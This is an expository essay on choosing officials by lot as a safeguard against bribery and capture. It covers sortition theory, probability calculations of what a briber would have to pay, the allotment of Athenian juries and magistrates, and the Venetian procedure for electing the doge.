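# Sortition and Lotteries as Safeguards Against Corruption

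## How choosing by lot could limit bribery and capture

Sortition is the filling of an office, jury or committee by random draw. The Athenians of the fifth and fourth centuries BC drew most of their magistrates by lot, several Italian city republics combined draws with votes, and courts in the English-speaking world still draw trial jurors from lists of citizens. Political theorists and reformers have returned to the practice in recent decades, and some computer networks now use it to pick committees of machines. Its supporters disagree about its purpose. In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone (2013) counted eight benefits that people claim for it, from fair shares of office to assemblies that resemble the population, and concluded that its strongest contribution was to prevent corruption and domination. They cautioned that although nobody can corrupt the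 selection, lobbying or bribing the people selected is "a different matter".

Transparency International, in *What is corruption?*, defines corruption as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". Bribery is one form of it. Capture is the lasting control of a public body by a faction or a private interest. The OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* (2017) emphasises that captured decisions consistently or repeatedly favour a specific interest over the public one. An official who takes a single bribe is corrupt, while a ministry that has written its rules to suit one industry for ten years is captured, perhaps without anyone there breaking a law. Some scholars use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters for lotteries because a fresh draw every year can break up lasting control even if it prevents no bribes.

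### Three uses of a lot

A city can choose by lot who will hold power. The names entered in the draw are the pool, and the people drawn are the panel. The draw takes the power of appointment away from everyone, including anyone who would have sold appointments.

A court can instead use a lottery to assign cases to judges who already hold their posts by appointment or election. This random assignment stops a litigant from steering a case to a friendly judge or learning early whom to bribe. It doesn't help if a minister has packed the court with loyalists, because every case will still go to one of them.

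A customs service can also choose by lot which containers to open. An importer then cannot know which shipments to keep free of contraband, and an officer cannot sell a promise that a particular container will pass unopened. The officer who opens a container can still take a bribe to report nothing, so an agency trying to prevent bribery may need to choose the inspector by lot as well.

Rotation, which often accompanies the use of lots, moves officials at intervals so that they do not keep dealing with the same people. It may or may not be random. In *Why lot*, Caserta, Pluchino and colleagues argue that high turnover in bodies filled by lot made it hard for members to build the reputations needed to exchange favours. This made negotiation slow and difficult, they argue, and gave vote-trading little chance to develop. But the historical bodies they describe also had short terms and limits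 on repeat service, so their history cannot show how much of the effect came from the draw.

### Keeping reasons out of a choice

Anyone who fills a post on merit has to weigh reasons for preferring one candidate over another. When a minister appoints an auditor, experience is a good reason, but loyalty to the minister and payment are bad ones. A minister who acts on a bad reason can nearly always give a good one as the justification.

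Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, built a general theory of lotteries around this sort of difficulty in his book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). A lottery prevents any reason, good or bad, from affecting the result, which Stone calls the sanitizing effect. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, it follows that lots should be drawn when the bad reasons this excludes outweigh the good ones.

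Discretion probably does nearly always leave an opening for corruption. Even when a written examination is marked blind, the people who set the questions or mark the scripts can sell the result. This is enough to support the argument for choosing by lot. Some versions of the argument go further and hold that any procedure open to good reasons must also be open to bad ones. That seems too strong, because a blind-marked examination rewards ability while keeping out a good deal of favouritism.

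The same reviewer complains that Stone conflates two requirements, keeping partiality out and giving everyone an equal chance. Only the first matters for preventing bribery. A weighted draw, such as one that gives populous districts more tickets, prevents bribery just as effectively as an equal draw, so long as nobody can set the weights to favor a client.

Oliver Dowlen reached a similar position through history. His interest began with a 1994 proposal for randomly selected monitors to watch secret services for human rights abuses. He saw the appeal but did not think it self-evident that a lot could counter factions, so he looked for an argument. Dowlen (2008), in *The Political Potential of Sortition*, identifies the defining feature of every lottery as the "blind break", a zone at its centre that excludes all rational activity. People act deliberately before the break, when they decide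 who goes into the pool and what powers the winners will have, and after it, when the winners take up their duties. In between, nobody's intentions can affect the outcome. Dowlen (2009) argues in *Sorting Out Sortition* that the political value of the draw lies mainly in protecting public selection from people who would subvert it for private or partisan ends, and that it gives this protection whatever the motives of those who set it up.

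Dowlen and Stone both call a use of lots "strong" when it depends on this absence of reasons and "weak" when it does not, as when two friends toss a coin to save time. They disagree about using lots to draw a representative sample of the population, which Dowlen counts as a weak use and Stone as a strong one.

In *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1*, Sutherland (2013) objected to this line of thought. He argued that the blind break can protect the integrity of any political system, including an aristocracy, and that it looks like the strongest use of a lot only because its proponents have defined lotteries by their lack of reason. Stone replied, in the discussion below the article, that every defence of a lottery relies on values from outside it, including Sutherland's own, since an aristocracy could equally draw a representative sample of aristocrats. Sutherland's complaint about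 definitions weakens the ranking of strong and weak uses, but it doesn't affect the mechanism, because nobody can steer an honest draw, however it is classified. His point about aristocracies still matters because a lot protects the people in the pool from each other but offers nothing to people outside it.

### The channels that a lot closes

Bagg (2024), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, gives the most specific account of how private interests influence officials, describing three routes and which of them selection by lot blocks.

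Choosing officials by lot could limit corruption partly by making it harder to influence who gets the job. Private actors can pressure whoever makes appointments, and money shapes elections, but a random draw leaves them nobody to pressure. Delannoi and colleagues also point out that a person who wants office in order to sell it will campaign harder than most, which gives them an advantage in an election but not in a lottery.

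Career ambition is another means of influence. Officials who hope for promotion, party favour or a well-paid job in the industry they regulate have reasons to please the people who can provide these things. Bagg thinks ordinary citizens serving briefly by lot have no such career to protect, so a private interest would have to rely on cash or threats. These are cruder tools, and he thinks they are far easier to police than a hint about a future directorship.

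The last is the shared outlook of a political class. Bagg argues that even a diverse group of professional politicians has common habits, such as deferring to expert opinion and looking for partisan advantage. He concedes that many of these habits serve the public well. They do harm when the experts are wrong or when partisanship keeps politicians from seeing a solution, and a panel of outsiders may then notice the error or the solution.

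Any honest draw stops an interested party from influencing who is selected. It prevents influence through career prospects only if service is short and the people drawn return to lives that the party cannot improve. Whether they share an outlook depends on the pool, so a lottery among senior judges would still select people with the outlook of senior judges.

### What a briber has to pay

Suppose a panel of k people is drawn by lot from a pool of N. In advance bribery, the briber acts before the draw and does not know who will serve. Each person in the pool has a k/N chance of being chosen, so the briber must pay N/k people for every seat he expects to gain. With 1,000 people and 11 seats, that is about 91 bribes per seat, compared with one per seat if he bribes people after the draw.

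Expected seats are not yet control of the panel. If the pool is large and the briber has bought a share p of it, the number X of bribed members on the panel follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = j) = C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of k. For a small pool the exact formula is the hypergeometric one, which allows for the fact that the same person cannot fill two seats. With B bribed people among the N:

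P(X = j) = C(B, j) × C(N − B, k − j) / C(N, k)

The chance that the briber holds a majority is the sum of these terms from the smallest majority up, or from 6 to 11 when there are 11 seats. The results for a large pool are as follows.

| Share of the pool bribed | One office | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
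| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |

A briber who has bribed a fifth of a large pool has a one in five chance of controlling a single office filled by lot, but only about a one in 86 chance of controlling a majority of an 11-member panel. His chance of a majority is lower in a small pool. If he has bribed 10 people out of 50, it is about 0.4% by the hypergeometric formula.

In the bottom row of the table, the effect of panel size is reversed. Once more than half the pool is dishonest, a larger panel is more likely to have a dishonest majority, because a larger random sample tends to resemble the pool more closely. Delannoi and colleagues likewise say that sortition can do nothing if most of the population wants office for venal purposes.

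The figures assume that bribed members vote as they were paid to, that the other members are honest and not swayed by them, and that a simple majority decides. The results depend heavily on the last assumption. If the panel must be unanimous and the briber only wants to block a decision, one bribed member is enough. With a fifth of the pool bribed, an 11-member panel will include at least one bribed member 91% of the time.

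A briber who acts before the draw has to buy 500 people in the 1,000-person pool to get an even chance of a majority. If he waits until after the draw, he needs only six. Bribing more people costs more and also raises the risk of exposure, since anyone he approaches could go to the police. If each approach carries a 1% risk of exposure, six approaches stay secret about 94% of the time and 200 approaches about 13%.

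A briber can make advance bribery cheaper by promising to pay only those who are selected. This lowers the monetary cost to that of bribery after the draw, though the briber still has to approach just as many people. A firm known for rewarding helpful officials may not need to approach anyone, because whoever the lottery picks can already expect a reward for helping, whatever the value of N/k.

### Where a lottery is open to attack

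An attacker can tamper with the list of names, rig the draw, try to influence the people drawn before they decide, or manipulate the information and agenda they receive.

Whoever controls the list of candidates can rig the result before the draw by keeping opponents off the list or packing it with friends. The list can also become skewed without anyone manipulating it. Suppose 5% of a population would sell their votes, and all of them volunteer to serve, while only one in ten of the rest do. About 34% of the volunteers would then be corrupt, and the chance of a corrupt majority on an 11-member panel would rise from about six in a million to about 14%. This is an argument for making service compulsory, or at least making refusal rare.

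Bagg observes that lotteries are so simple and transparent that they are hard to rig, and he suggests that this is why factions that distrust each other could agree to use them. This applies to tokens pulled from a bag in a public square, but much less to a number that an official's computer produces in a back office, where the public has to take the official's word. Such cases need a verifiable draw, one whose fairness outsiders can check afterwards.

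After the draw, the names are known or soon will be, and a briber needs to pay only one person per seat instead of an average of N/k, where N is the number of people in the pool and k is the number of seats. Delannoi and colleagues say that protection at this stage requires the people drawn to take office immediately, and the authorities to either isolate them from outsiders or control and monitor access to them. Neither measure prevents a reward that arrives years later.

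The people drawn also have to rely on others to explain the question and the facts. An interested party that writes the briefing papers, picks the witnesses or frames the options may not need to bribe anyone. Bagg regards this as the great danger of a legislature chosen by lot, because lawmaking is open-ended and novices would need long training. Their trainers and facilitators would become very powerful, and concentrated interests would go to extraordinary lengths to capture them. Shortening the terms to limit bribery would make the novices depend on them even more.

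### What a lot throws away

Landa and Pevnick (2020) argue in detail, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, that choosing by lot discards both competence and the discipline of re-election. An elected politician who wants to keep the seat can do only so many corrupt favors before voters notice. Someone drawn by lot leaves at the end of the term regardless of performance. A trade group known for rewarding former legislators handsomely would therefore find it easier to influence legislators than it does now, and pleasing the group may be the best way for the person drawn to profit from their only term in office.

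They consider three defences and find each of them wanting:

- Civic duty might hold people back, but the system would then rest on officials giving up large gains voluntarily, when no single official's honesty is enough to keep the norm alive.
- Severe penalties for abuse of office might work better, as they seem to have done in some historical systems. The threat would also frighten cautious people into declining to serve, and so distort the pool.
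- Resemblance to the public would discourage laws that harm most people. It would not stop members from raising their own pay and pensions, or from doing a favour for a narrow interest.

Inexperience in a policy area also forces members to rely on civil servants and lobbyists, and a civil servant who dislikes a decision can delay it until the next draw. Longer terms would reduce that reliance but would also give members the contacts and knowledge that make their influence worth buying. Landa and Pevnick see no term length that avoids both problems.

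Their argument is about incentives. They could not test it on a real case because no country has run a legislature chosen wholly by lot, though later experiments have examined how much elections discipline officeholders. The argument still weakens Bagg's claim about careers. Selection by lot removes the wish to stay in office but not the wish for a good job afterwards. A juror who sits for three days on a merger worth billions has, if anything, more to sell per day than a member of parliament. But short service leaves little time to strike a bargain or to build the long acquaintance that lets two parties trust each other to keep it.

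Defenders of sortition can concede much of this and choose the task accordingly, as Stone's rule already requires. A draw keeps both good and bad reasons out of a selection, and losing the good ones matters more where the work needs years of knowledge and the public must be able to punish failure. The balance shifts toward a draw when the question is narrow, the standard for answering it already exists and the main worry is that somebody will rig the result. Bagg accordingly wants citizens drawn by lot to oversee officials and not to legislate, and Delannoi and colleagues would use them as impartial guardians of the political process. Landa and Pevnick also leave room for random bodies that inform decisions without the authority to make them.

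Mixed selection, which combines lots with votes or with a vetted list, can still take some account of competence. An examining board can first remove the unqualified, and a draw can then choose among the rest. This restores some of the good reasons for choosing one candidate over another, but it also gives the board power over the list of names, and interested parties will want to buy that power.

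## Athens: magistrates and jurors chosen by lot

As far as anyone knows, no other Greek city filled public offices by lot on the scale that Athens did. The fullest account of its methods is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise attributed to Aristotle that describes the city around 330 BC. By then Athens filled nearly every routine post by lot. Each of the ten tribes that made up the citizen body supplied fifty members of the Council of 500, which prepared all the business of the Assembly, the open meeting where citizens voted on policy. Boards of ten, usually with one man from each tribe, leased out the mines, received the taxes, repaired the temples and audited other officials. Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, counts several hundred officials chosen by lot each year, in addition to 6,000 jurors, in a city with at least 30,000 male citizens.

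The Athenians held elections only for work they thought needed particular skill. They elected the ten generals and all other military officers, the treasurer of the military funds, the commissioners of the fund that paid for festivals, and the superintendent of the springs. A general could stand again as often as he liked, and the voters re-elected Pericles fifteen times. A man chosen by lot normally served for one year and could never hold that office again, except that he could sit on the Council twice. The Council's president, also chosen by lot, kept the public seal and the keys to the treasuries for one night and day, and could never hold the post again.

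Local draws proved easy to corrupt. The demes, the 139 villages and city districts where citizens registered, once filled some magistracies by lot, but Aristotle reports that they "used to sell the elections". The city responded by drawing for those posts from whole tribes, each containing about fourteen demes, though the demes kept their role in choosing councillors and dockyard guards. Aristotle does not explain how the sales worked, but in a small village it presumably took little money to persuade the few other candidates to stand aside.

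The Council, whose members were chosen by lot, also lost a power because of favouritism. It had once judged the plans for public buildings and the contract for the robe of the goddess Athena, but the Athenians transferred both decisions to a jury. Jurors were also chosen by lot, so a jury probably seemed safer because it served for less time. A contractor had a year to get to know the councillors but only a few hours to approach a jury.

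### From fixed courts to a daily draw

In the fifth century BC, Athens enrolled 6,000 jurors, and for a time each seems to have served regularly in the same court. Part of the evidence is Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps* (422 BC), in which a chorus of old comrades sets off for jury service together. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* (2015), a conference paper on the changes that followed, infers that such groups served in one court for long periods and that this predictability invited corruption. A defendant who knew which court would try him could work out which jurors to bribe long before the trial.

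Anytus, a general who later became one of the accusers of Socrates, is supposed to have been the first to bribe a jury. Prosecutors blamed him for the loss of Pylos, an Athenian outpost in the Peloponnese, in 409 BC, and Aristotle says that he escaped by bribing the jurors. Aristotle does not say how many jurors Anytus paid or how he reached them. He tells the story right after describing how Pericles introduced pay for jurors, which some critics blamed for lowering the quality of juries, because ordinary people were keener to serve than the better-off.

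No surviving account describes the later reforms as a response to Anytus. Conover's *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms* (2014) dates the law that made bribing a court punishable by death to between 440 and 409 BC, so the law may be older than Anytus's trial. Conover dates the next change, which assigned jurors to courts only on the day they served, to between 420 and 380 BC.

By about 390 BC each juror belonged to a lettered section, and a morning draw decided which letters went to which court. Another of Aristophanes' comedies, *Wealth* (388), alludes to men who had got hold of several letters. According to *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, a spare letter improved a man's chance of getting into court, or into the court where somebody was offering bribes. The city then moved its allotment machines into the agora, the central square, and began to assign jurors individually. Conover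 dates the machines to the 370s, although the word for them already occurs in a comedy of 392. The link between reform and corruption is stronger here than in the case of Anytus, but it rests largely on jokes and historians' reconstructions from them.

### A court day around 330 BC

Aristotle describes the procedure in its final form in chapters 63 to 69 of the treatise. Jurors arrived at ten entrances, one for each tribe. Each man carried a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme and one of ten letters. The letters divided each tribe into sections of about equal size. Jurors had to be over thirty, owe no debt to the state and have their civil rights. Anyone who served without qualifying could be prosecuted. The named ticket also made it harder to send a substitute.

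Each prospective juror dropped his ticket into the chest marked with his letter. An attendant shook the chests, and an archon, one of the nine chief magistrates, drew one ticket from each. The ten men whose tickets he drew then hung up everyone else's. Aristotle explains that they were chosen by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the result.

Ticket-hangers put the tickets into the kleroterion, an allotment machine made of an upright slab with columns of slots, one column to a letter, and a tube down the side. Each tribe had two machines with five columns apiece. The archon poured black and white dice into the tube and released them one at a time, one for each row. All five men in a row served if their die was white and went home if it was black. To fill three courts of 500, each tribe had to supply 150 jurors, which meant 30 white dice, or 15 in each machine.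 Neither the archon nor the ticket-hangers could tell which rows the white dice would reach, so it was pointless to pay them for a place on the jury.

Historians know the mechanism mainly from later examples. In the 1930s, the archaeologist Sterling Dow worked out that some slotted marble blocks from Athens were the machines Aristotle had described. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, notes that most of the surviving machines come from the Hellenistic period, after the great age of the democracy, and that the only firmly dated one is from 162/1 BC. Demont thinks the early fourth-century machines were probably wooden.

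Each man selected then drew a counter marked with a court's letter from a vase. He had to show it to the archon, who threw his ticket into the chest for that court. Aristotle says this was to stop anyone from gathering jurors of his own choice in one place. An attendant then handed the juror a staff in the colour painted over that court's door, so he could be spotted if he went to a different one. His ticket also went to the assigned court, where officials used it to call him up for his pay. At the entrance he received an official token, whose purpose Aristotle does not explain. *Aristotle's Athenaion Politeia 65,2*, an article on this token, distinguishes it from the bronze one he received after voting.

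The city decided which magistrate would preside in each court only after the courts were full. Two officials, also chosen by lot, drew magistrates' names from one box and court colours from another, so a magistrate could not arrange matters with a court beforehand. Once inside, he drew the names of five jurors, one to run the water-clock that timed the speeches and four to count the votes. This protected the litigants against a bribed timekeeper or vote counter.

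A court heard four private cases or one public case in a day, and the jurors voted immediately after the speeches. Each juror received two bronze ballots with a peg through the middle, one pierced for the prosecution and one solid for the defence. Officials handed them out in view of both litigants, so that nobody could get two of the same kind. *Toward a Study of Athenian Voting Procedure* describes how the juror covered the ends of each peg with thumb and forefinger to conceal which ballot was which. He dropped the ballot that counted into a bronze urn, whose lid admitted only one ballot at a time, and the other into a wooden urn. A simple majority decided the case, and a tie acquitted the defendant.

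The secret ballot prevented a briber from checking how a juror had voted. The briber could instead promise to pay every juror if he won the case. But then each juror could collect the money however he had voted, and one vote among 501 was very unlikely to change the verdict.

### Why so many draws?

If someone has bribed a tenth of the jurors, about a tenth of any court will be in his pay, whether the city holds one fair draw or four. Most of the layers help only when someone rigs one of them. An archon who managed to control the dice would still not control the counters that sent jurors to different courts. A dishonest ticket-hanger filled only one column, so he could not put five friends in the same row. Jurors who slipped past the coloured staffs to gather in one court would still not know which case they were going to hear.

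Nobody knows how the jurors got their letters, and Dow wondered why a system that saved time by selecting five men at once did not select ten. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* suggests that the letters were meant to balance the regions, in which case the rows had little to do with bribery. Each tribe combined districts from the city, the coast and the interior, and if officials handed out letters by district, any row of five would contain at least one man from each region.

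The classicist Victor Bers emphasised ceremony and thought the procedure reassured people who were not on the jury. Conover thinks it also affected the jurors, by splitting up tribes and sections, the groups in which men could most easily collude, and by reminding each juror, as he walked to court with a coloured staff, that he was now a judge. That is plausible but would be hard to test.

### What it would have cost to buy a court

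When a court of 501 was drawn from 6,000 jurors, a briber who paid before the draw had to bribe about 12 jurors for every seat he could expect to win. He had to bribe around 3,000 for an even chance of a majority, but only 251 if he waited until after the draw. Because the court was so large, his chances fell steeply if he bribed fewer than half the pool. By the formula for small pools in the previous section, 2,700 bribed jurors would have given him about a 1% chance of a majority, and 2,400 about one in a million.

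These figures assume that all 6,000 jurors turned up. Attendance was voluntary, but jurors who had been bribed would have come. If only 2,000 came in total, 1,000 bribed jurors among them would have been enough for an even chance of a majority.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. Jurors earned three obols (half a drachma) a day, so at ten days' pay each, bribing 251 of them would have cost 1,255 drachmas, and bribing 3,000 would have cost 15,000. An Athenian court once fined the general Timotheus 100 talents, or 600,000 drachmas, for bribery, so a rich defendant could easily have thought either sum worth paying. Keeping the bribes secret would have been harder. At the 1% risk of exposure per approach used earlier, all 251 approaches would stay secret about 8% of the time. After the 370s, he also had to make them between the morning draw and the vote, to men already on their way into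 a guarded court. Under the older arrangement, he could have approached the same 251 people over several weeks, which may be how Anytus bribed his jury.

Aristotle approved of the transfer of judicial powers from the Council to the people because "small bodies are more open to corruption", whether by money or by influence.

### Scrutiny, boards and audits

To keep magistrates honest, the Athenians supplemented the lot with a public scrutiny that every magistrate, elected or not, had to pass before taking office. Archons were examined twice, first before the Council and then before a court. The examiners asked a man who his parents and grandparents were, where his family tombs lay, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service. These questions tested his standing and conduct but not his ability. The examiners then invited accusations.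 In earlier times, if no accuser came forward, a single person cast a formal vote to approve him. By Aristotle's day everyone had to vote, so a dishonest man who had got rid of his accusers might still be rejected.

A magistrate usually served with nine colleagues, most often from nine other tribes, so a briber might have to pay off several of them. The Assembly voted ten times a year on whether the magistrates should stay in office, and ten councillors chosen by lot checked their accounts at the same intervals.

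When a magistrate's year in office ended, officials chosen by lot audited his accounts in full and brought them before a jury. If convicted of embezzling or taking bribes, he had to repay ten times the sum. For three days after the audit, any citizen could bring a further complaint against him to an examiner who sat in the marketplace beside the statue of the tribe's hero. Conover reports that in some procedures the penalty for bribery could be death.

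The audits may have been less thorough than they sound. Conover writes that the city allowed only three days to audit some 1,200 officials, or about 400 a day. Conover also counts only seventeen attested audit trials in the history of the democracy, seven of them for bribery.

### The record of bribery

Conover lists 32 certain trials for bribery and 22 less certain ones. The gravest cases went through a procedure called *eisangelia*, or denunciation, which the Athenians also used for treason. The defendants in the twelve securely attested denunciations for bribery were all generals, ambassadors or public speakers, and none was an official chosen by lot. In the ten cases with a known outcome, eight defendants were sentenced to death, Timotheus received his enormous fine, and one man went free.

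This apparently good evidence for the lot has at least two other explanations. Officials chosen by lot had less discretion, as Conover notes, and so less to offer in return for a bribe. They also had fewer enemies. Of the 24 bribery suits in which both parties are known, political rivals brought 23. An inspector of weights who would be a private citizen again the next year had no such rivals, and if he took a few drachmas from a grain dealer, the case was unlikely to reach court or be recorded. Audit trials, which did not depend on a denunciation, involved both elected officials and those chosen by lot.

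The Athenian definition of bribery makes the counts even harder to interpret. The main law punished gifts given or received "to the harm of the people", so a gift that did no visible harm was not a bribe. Conover argues that trials were often about whether a policy had turned out badly. Such a law put a general who failed to take a city in much more danger than a market inspector.

No juror is known to have been tried for accepting a bribe, and nobody is known to have used the special suits against people who bribed courts. But people still suspected corruption after the allotment machines were introduced. A generation later, in 346/5 BC, the city re-registered all its citizens because people feared that foreigners had bought their way onto the rolls, some of them through corrupt citizenship trials. Conover also finds the evidence George Calhoun collected in 1913 persuasive that political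 clubs could sometimes influence juries.

The lot could not control the speakers who dominated the Assembly, because nobody appointed them. Any citizen could propose a policy, and one who took money to do so might influence thousands of honest voters. Athens tried to deal with this by prosecution, and rivals eventually charged Demosthenes, the most famous speaker, and nine others with bribery.

Conover accepts that nobody can measure how much bribery the reforms prevented, but argues that over time they pushed Athens towards less disruptive kinds of bribery. He gives much of the credit to the right of any citizen to prosecute, rather than to the lot. That seems fair for magistrates, since the lot was combined with so many other precautions that its own effect is impossible to isolate. The case for the lot is stronger in the courts. Jurors faced no audit after their service and had no superior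 to discipline them, so any protection had to come mostly from the draw, the size of the court, the secret vote and the shortness of the day.

### Why the Athenians used lots

Aristotle's remarks about tampering explain steps in a procedure that took generations to develop, but not why the Athenians began to fill offices by lot. Malkin and Blok (2024), in *Greeks Drawing Lots*, find no ancient source that explains why. The earliest example they accept comes from shortly after 594 BC, when the lawgiver Solon introduced a draw to choose the archons and the treasurers of Athena from wealthy men selected beforehand. The Athenians soon gave up the draw for archons. They restored it in 487 and began to extend lots to citizens at large only after 462.

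The French historian Fustel de Coulanges argued in the nineteenth century that the Greeks used lots to leave the choice to the gods. Mogens Hansen, in his history of the Athenian democracy (1991), replied that no reliable source proves this. Demont has reopened the question, citing the prayers that accompany lots in Homer, the sanctuary where the Athenians held the draw for offices, and a passage in which Plato calls rule by lot dear to the gods. He concludes that the practice was originally aristocratic and religious, and that democracy gave it a new meaning by gradually making more people eligible.

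Malkin and Blok also start from Homer but read him differently. In the *Iliad*, Zeus, Poseidon and Hades divide the world by lot, and Malkin remarks that three gods would hardly draw lots to discover the will of the gods. In his view, the gods presided over most draws without deciding them. The Athenian scrutiny supports this view, since a court could reject a man after the lot had chosen him, which would be odd if the Athenians believed the gods had appointed him.

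Malkin sees the lot as an expression of equality. For three centuries before the democracy, Greeks had used it to share out land, booty, inheritances and sacrificial meat among people who counted as equals. Blok, who wrote the second half of the study, thinks public office fitted this tradition badly because it was an honour that raised one man above others. But a draw reduced the competition for office by removing "all love and hatred" from the choice. This is close to the modern argument that a lottery shuts out bad reasons for choosing someone, although Blok is concerned more with rivalry than with bribery.

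Other historians explain the lot mainly in terms of power. James Headlam, whose 1891 monograph on the Athenian lot went to press before scholars had the Aristotelian treatise, argued that selection by lot kept officials too weak to rival the Assembly. Hansen likewise thought the Athenians wanted to limit the power of officeholders and give everyone a turn.

These purposes are compatible, and they may have differed between 594 and 330 BC. There is good evidence that the lot was a deliberate defence against corruption in the fourth-century courts and for the posts that the demes had sold, but almost no evidence that it was originally adopted for that reason. Opponents of democracy also saw a use for the lot. The oligarchs who seized Athens in 411 BC drew up a constitution that restricted power to a few thousand men and provided for the council's vote-counters and daily president to be chosen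 by lot.

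## Venice: lots and votes in the election of the doge

Venice was an oligarchy throughout the five centuries in which it used lots to help choose the doge, its head of state, who held office for life. Only Great Council members aged thirty or older took part in the first draw for his electors. The council was an assembly of male nobles that had about 480 members in 1268 and later more than 2,000.

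Many early doges kept the office in the family by naming a co-ruler to succeed them, until the Venetians abolished the practice in the mid-eleventh century. A popular assembly then elected the doge. After the assassination of Vitale II Michiel in 1172, the new Great Council took over the election and appointed eleven electors. From 1178 it instead named four men, who chose forty electors, each with the approval of at least three of the four. The forty elected the doge by simple majority. In 1229 they split evenly and had to settle the matter by lot, so the city added a forty-first elector. Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, describes these changes as almost a hundred years of trial and error. The reform of 1268 kept the forty-one electors but added a series of draws by lot to their selection, and the Venetians used this system with small changes until the republic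 fell in 1797.

### The ten rounds

Each round but the last produced a group, or college, that carried out the next one.

| Round | Method | People chosen | Approvals each needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 | none |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | none |
| 3 | Vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | none |
| 5 | Vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | none |
| 7 | Vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | none |
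| 9 | Vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

A chronicle translated in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the first election under these rules, which Lorenzo Tiepolo won. Every member of the council took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls contained a slip of parchment marked "Lector". Officials broke the balls open in front of everyone. The thirty men with slips held a similar draw that left nine, who withdrew to agree on forty names. In the later draws, an eleven-year-old child took the balls out of a hat, one for each man as he came up. The chronicler's numbers match the table except in round five, where he has eight of the twelve agreeing instead of nine.

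The usual explanation for drawing thirty men and then immediately drawing nine of them is that nobody could properly mix 480 balls in one urn, but thirty were easy to mix. On this account, the second draw made up for any poor mixing in the first.

No family could have more than one member in any college, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. The second rule and part of the first may date from after 1268. According to the archivist Da Mosto (1937), in *Doge*, the ban on candidates' relatives among the forty-one and the ban on two electors from the same house both date from 1473.

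### Why the draws alternated with votes

The draws prevented anyone from knowing in advance who the forty-one electors would be. A noble who wanted to bribe them had to wait until eleven men named them. Those eleven were drawn by lot from forty-five men, whom another nine had named. The earlier rounds alternated between lots and votes in the same way, starting with a draw of wax balls in the council chamber.

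The votes gave an advantage to candidates with wide support. In a pure lottery for the office, every candidate has the same chance, however few supporters he has. Under the Venetian rules, a popular man was more likely to have supporters in a college, and they could vote more of his supporters into the next one.

In every vote before the last, a nominee needed three-quarters of the college, rounded up. Mowbray and Gollmann, in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, seem to have been the first to notice this, and they trace it to the three votes out of four required in 1178. With colleges of these sizes, even four smaller factions together could not reach the threshold without the largest one.

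But the draws could not stop someone who had already bribed a college's members. If he bought seven of the nine men in round three, he could fill all forty places in the next college with his friends, and the following draw could then select only them. He would need about forty friends from different families, which was difficult but not impossible for a large faction. The city therefore shut the electors in a wing of the ducal palace until they had finished. Workmen boarded up the windows, the electors ate and slept inside, and nobody could communicate with them. The city also made campaigning a crime against the state.

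The speed of the process also helped. According to Molinari, the first nine rounds took three days on average. The last round could take only a few hours, although in 1618 the forty-one electors took thirty days to elect Nicolò Donà.

### What a briber could expect

Mowbray and Gollmann published their analysis of the Venetian method in 2007. They were interested in how computers might elect a leader when an attacker could control some of them, and wanted to know whether the method was as ridiculous as it looks.

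In the model, the electorate consists of two factions, each loyal to one candidate. When a faction has enough votes in a college, it fills the next college with as many of its own members as it can. When neither has enough, the two must negotiate, and each gets a share of the next college in proportion to its share of the current one. The model leaves out the family rule, and a simple majority of the forty-one elects the doge, whereas the real rules required 25 votes.

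A man who takes a bribe behaves in this model just like a loyal member of the briber's faction. The authors ask what share q of the electorate a briber must corrupt to win with a given probability d. In a large electorate, the answer depends on how many of the nine men drawn in round two are his:

d = Σ a(i) × C(9, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(9 − i), summed from i = 0 to 9

The terms after a(i) are the binomial formula used earlier for panels, and they give the chance that exactly i of the nine are bribed. The factor a(i) is the chance that the briber's candidate then wins. It is zero if the briber has two men or fewer, because the other side has the seven votes it needs, and one if he has seven or more. The calculation for a briber who has bribed 30% of the electorate follows.

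| Bribed men among the nine | Chance of drawing this many | Chance of winning from there | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 46.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.1955 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 0.3929 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 0.6071 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.8045 | 1.7% |
| 7 to 9 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.4% |

His total chance is about 18.5%. Mowbray and Gollmann compare the procedure with two simpler ones. In a simple majority vote, the whole electorate votes once. In a random ballot, everyone writes down a name and an official pulls a single slip from an urn. The formula gives these chances of success for a briber in a large electorate:

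| Share of electorate bribed | Venetian procedure | Random ballot | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 18.5% | 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 33.4% | 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 66.6% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 81.5% | 70% | 100% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 90% | 100% |

A simple majority vote is the safest of the three procedures against a briber who controls less than half the electorate, since he cannot win. If he controls more than half, he is certain to win a majority vote, while the Venetian procedure still gives the honest voters some chance. To be 90% sure of winning under the Venetian procedure, he would need to control about 77% of the electorate. With 480 voters, that means bribing roughly 370 people instead of the 241 needed for a majority.

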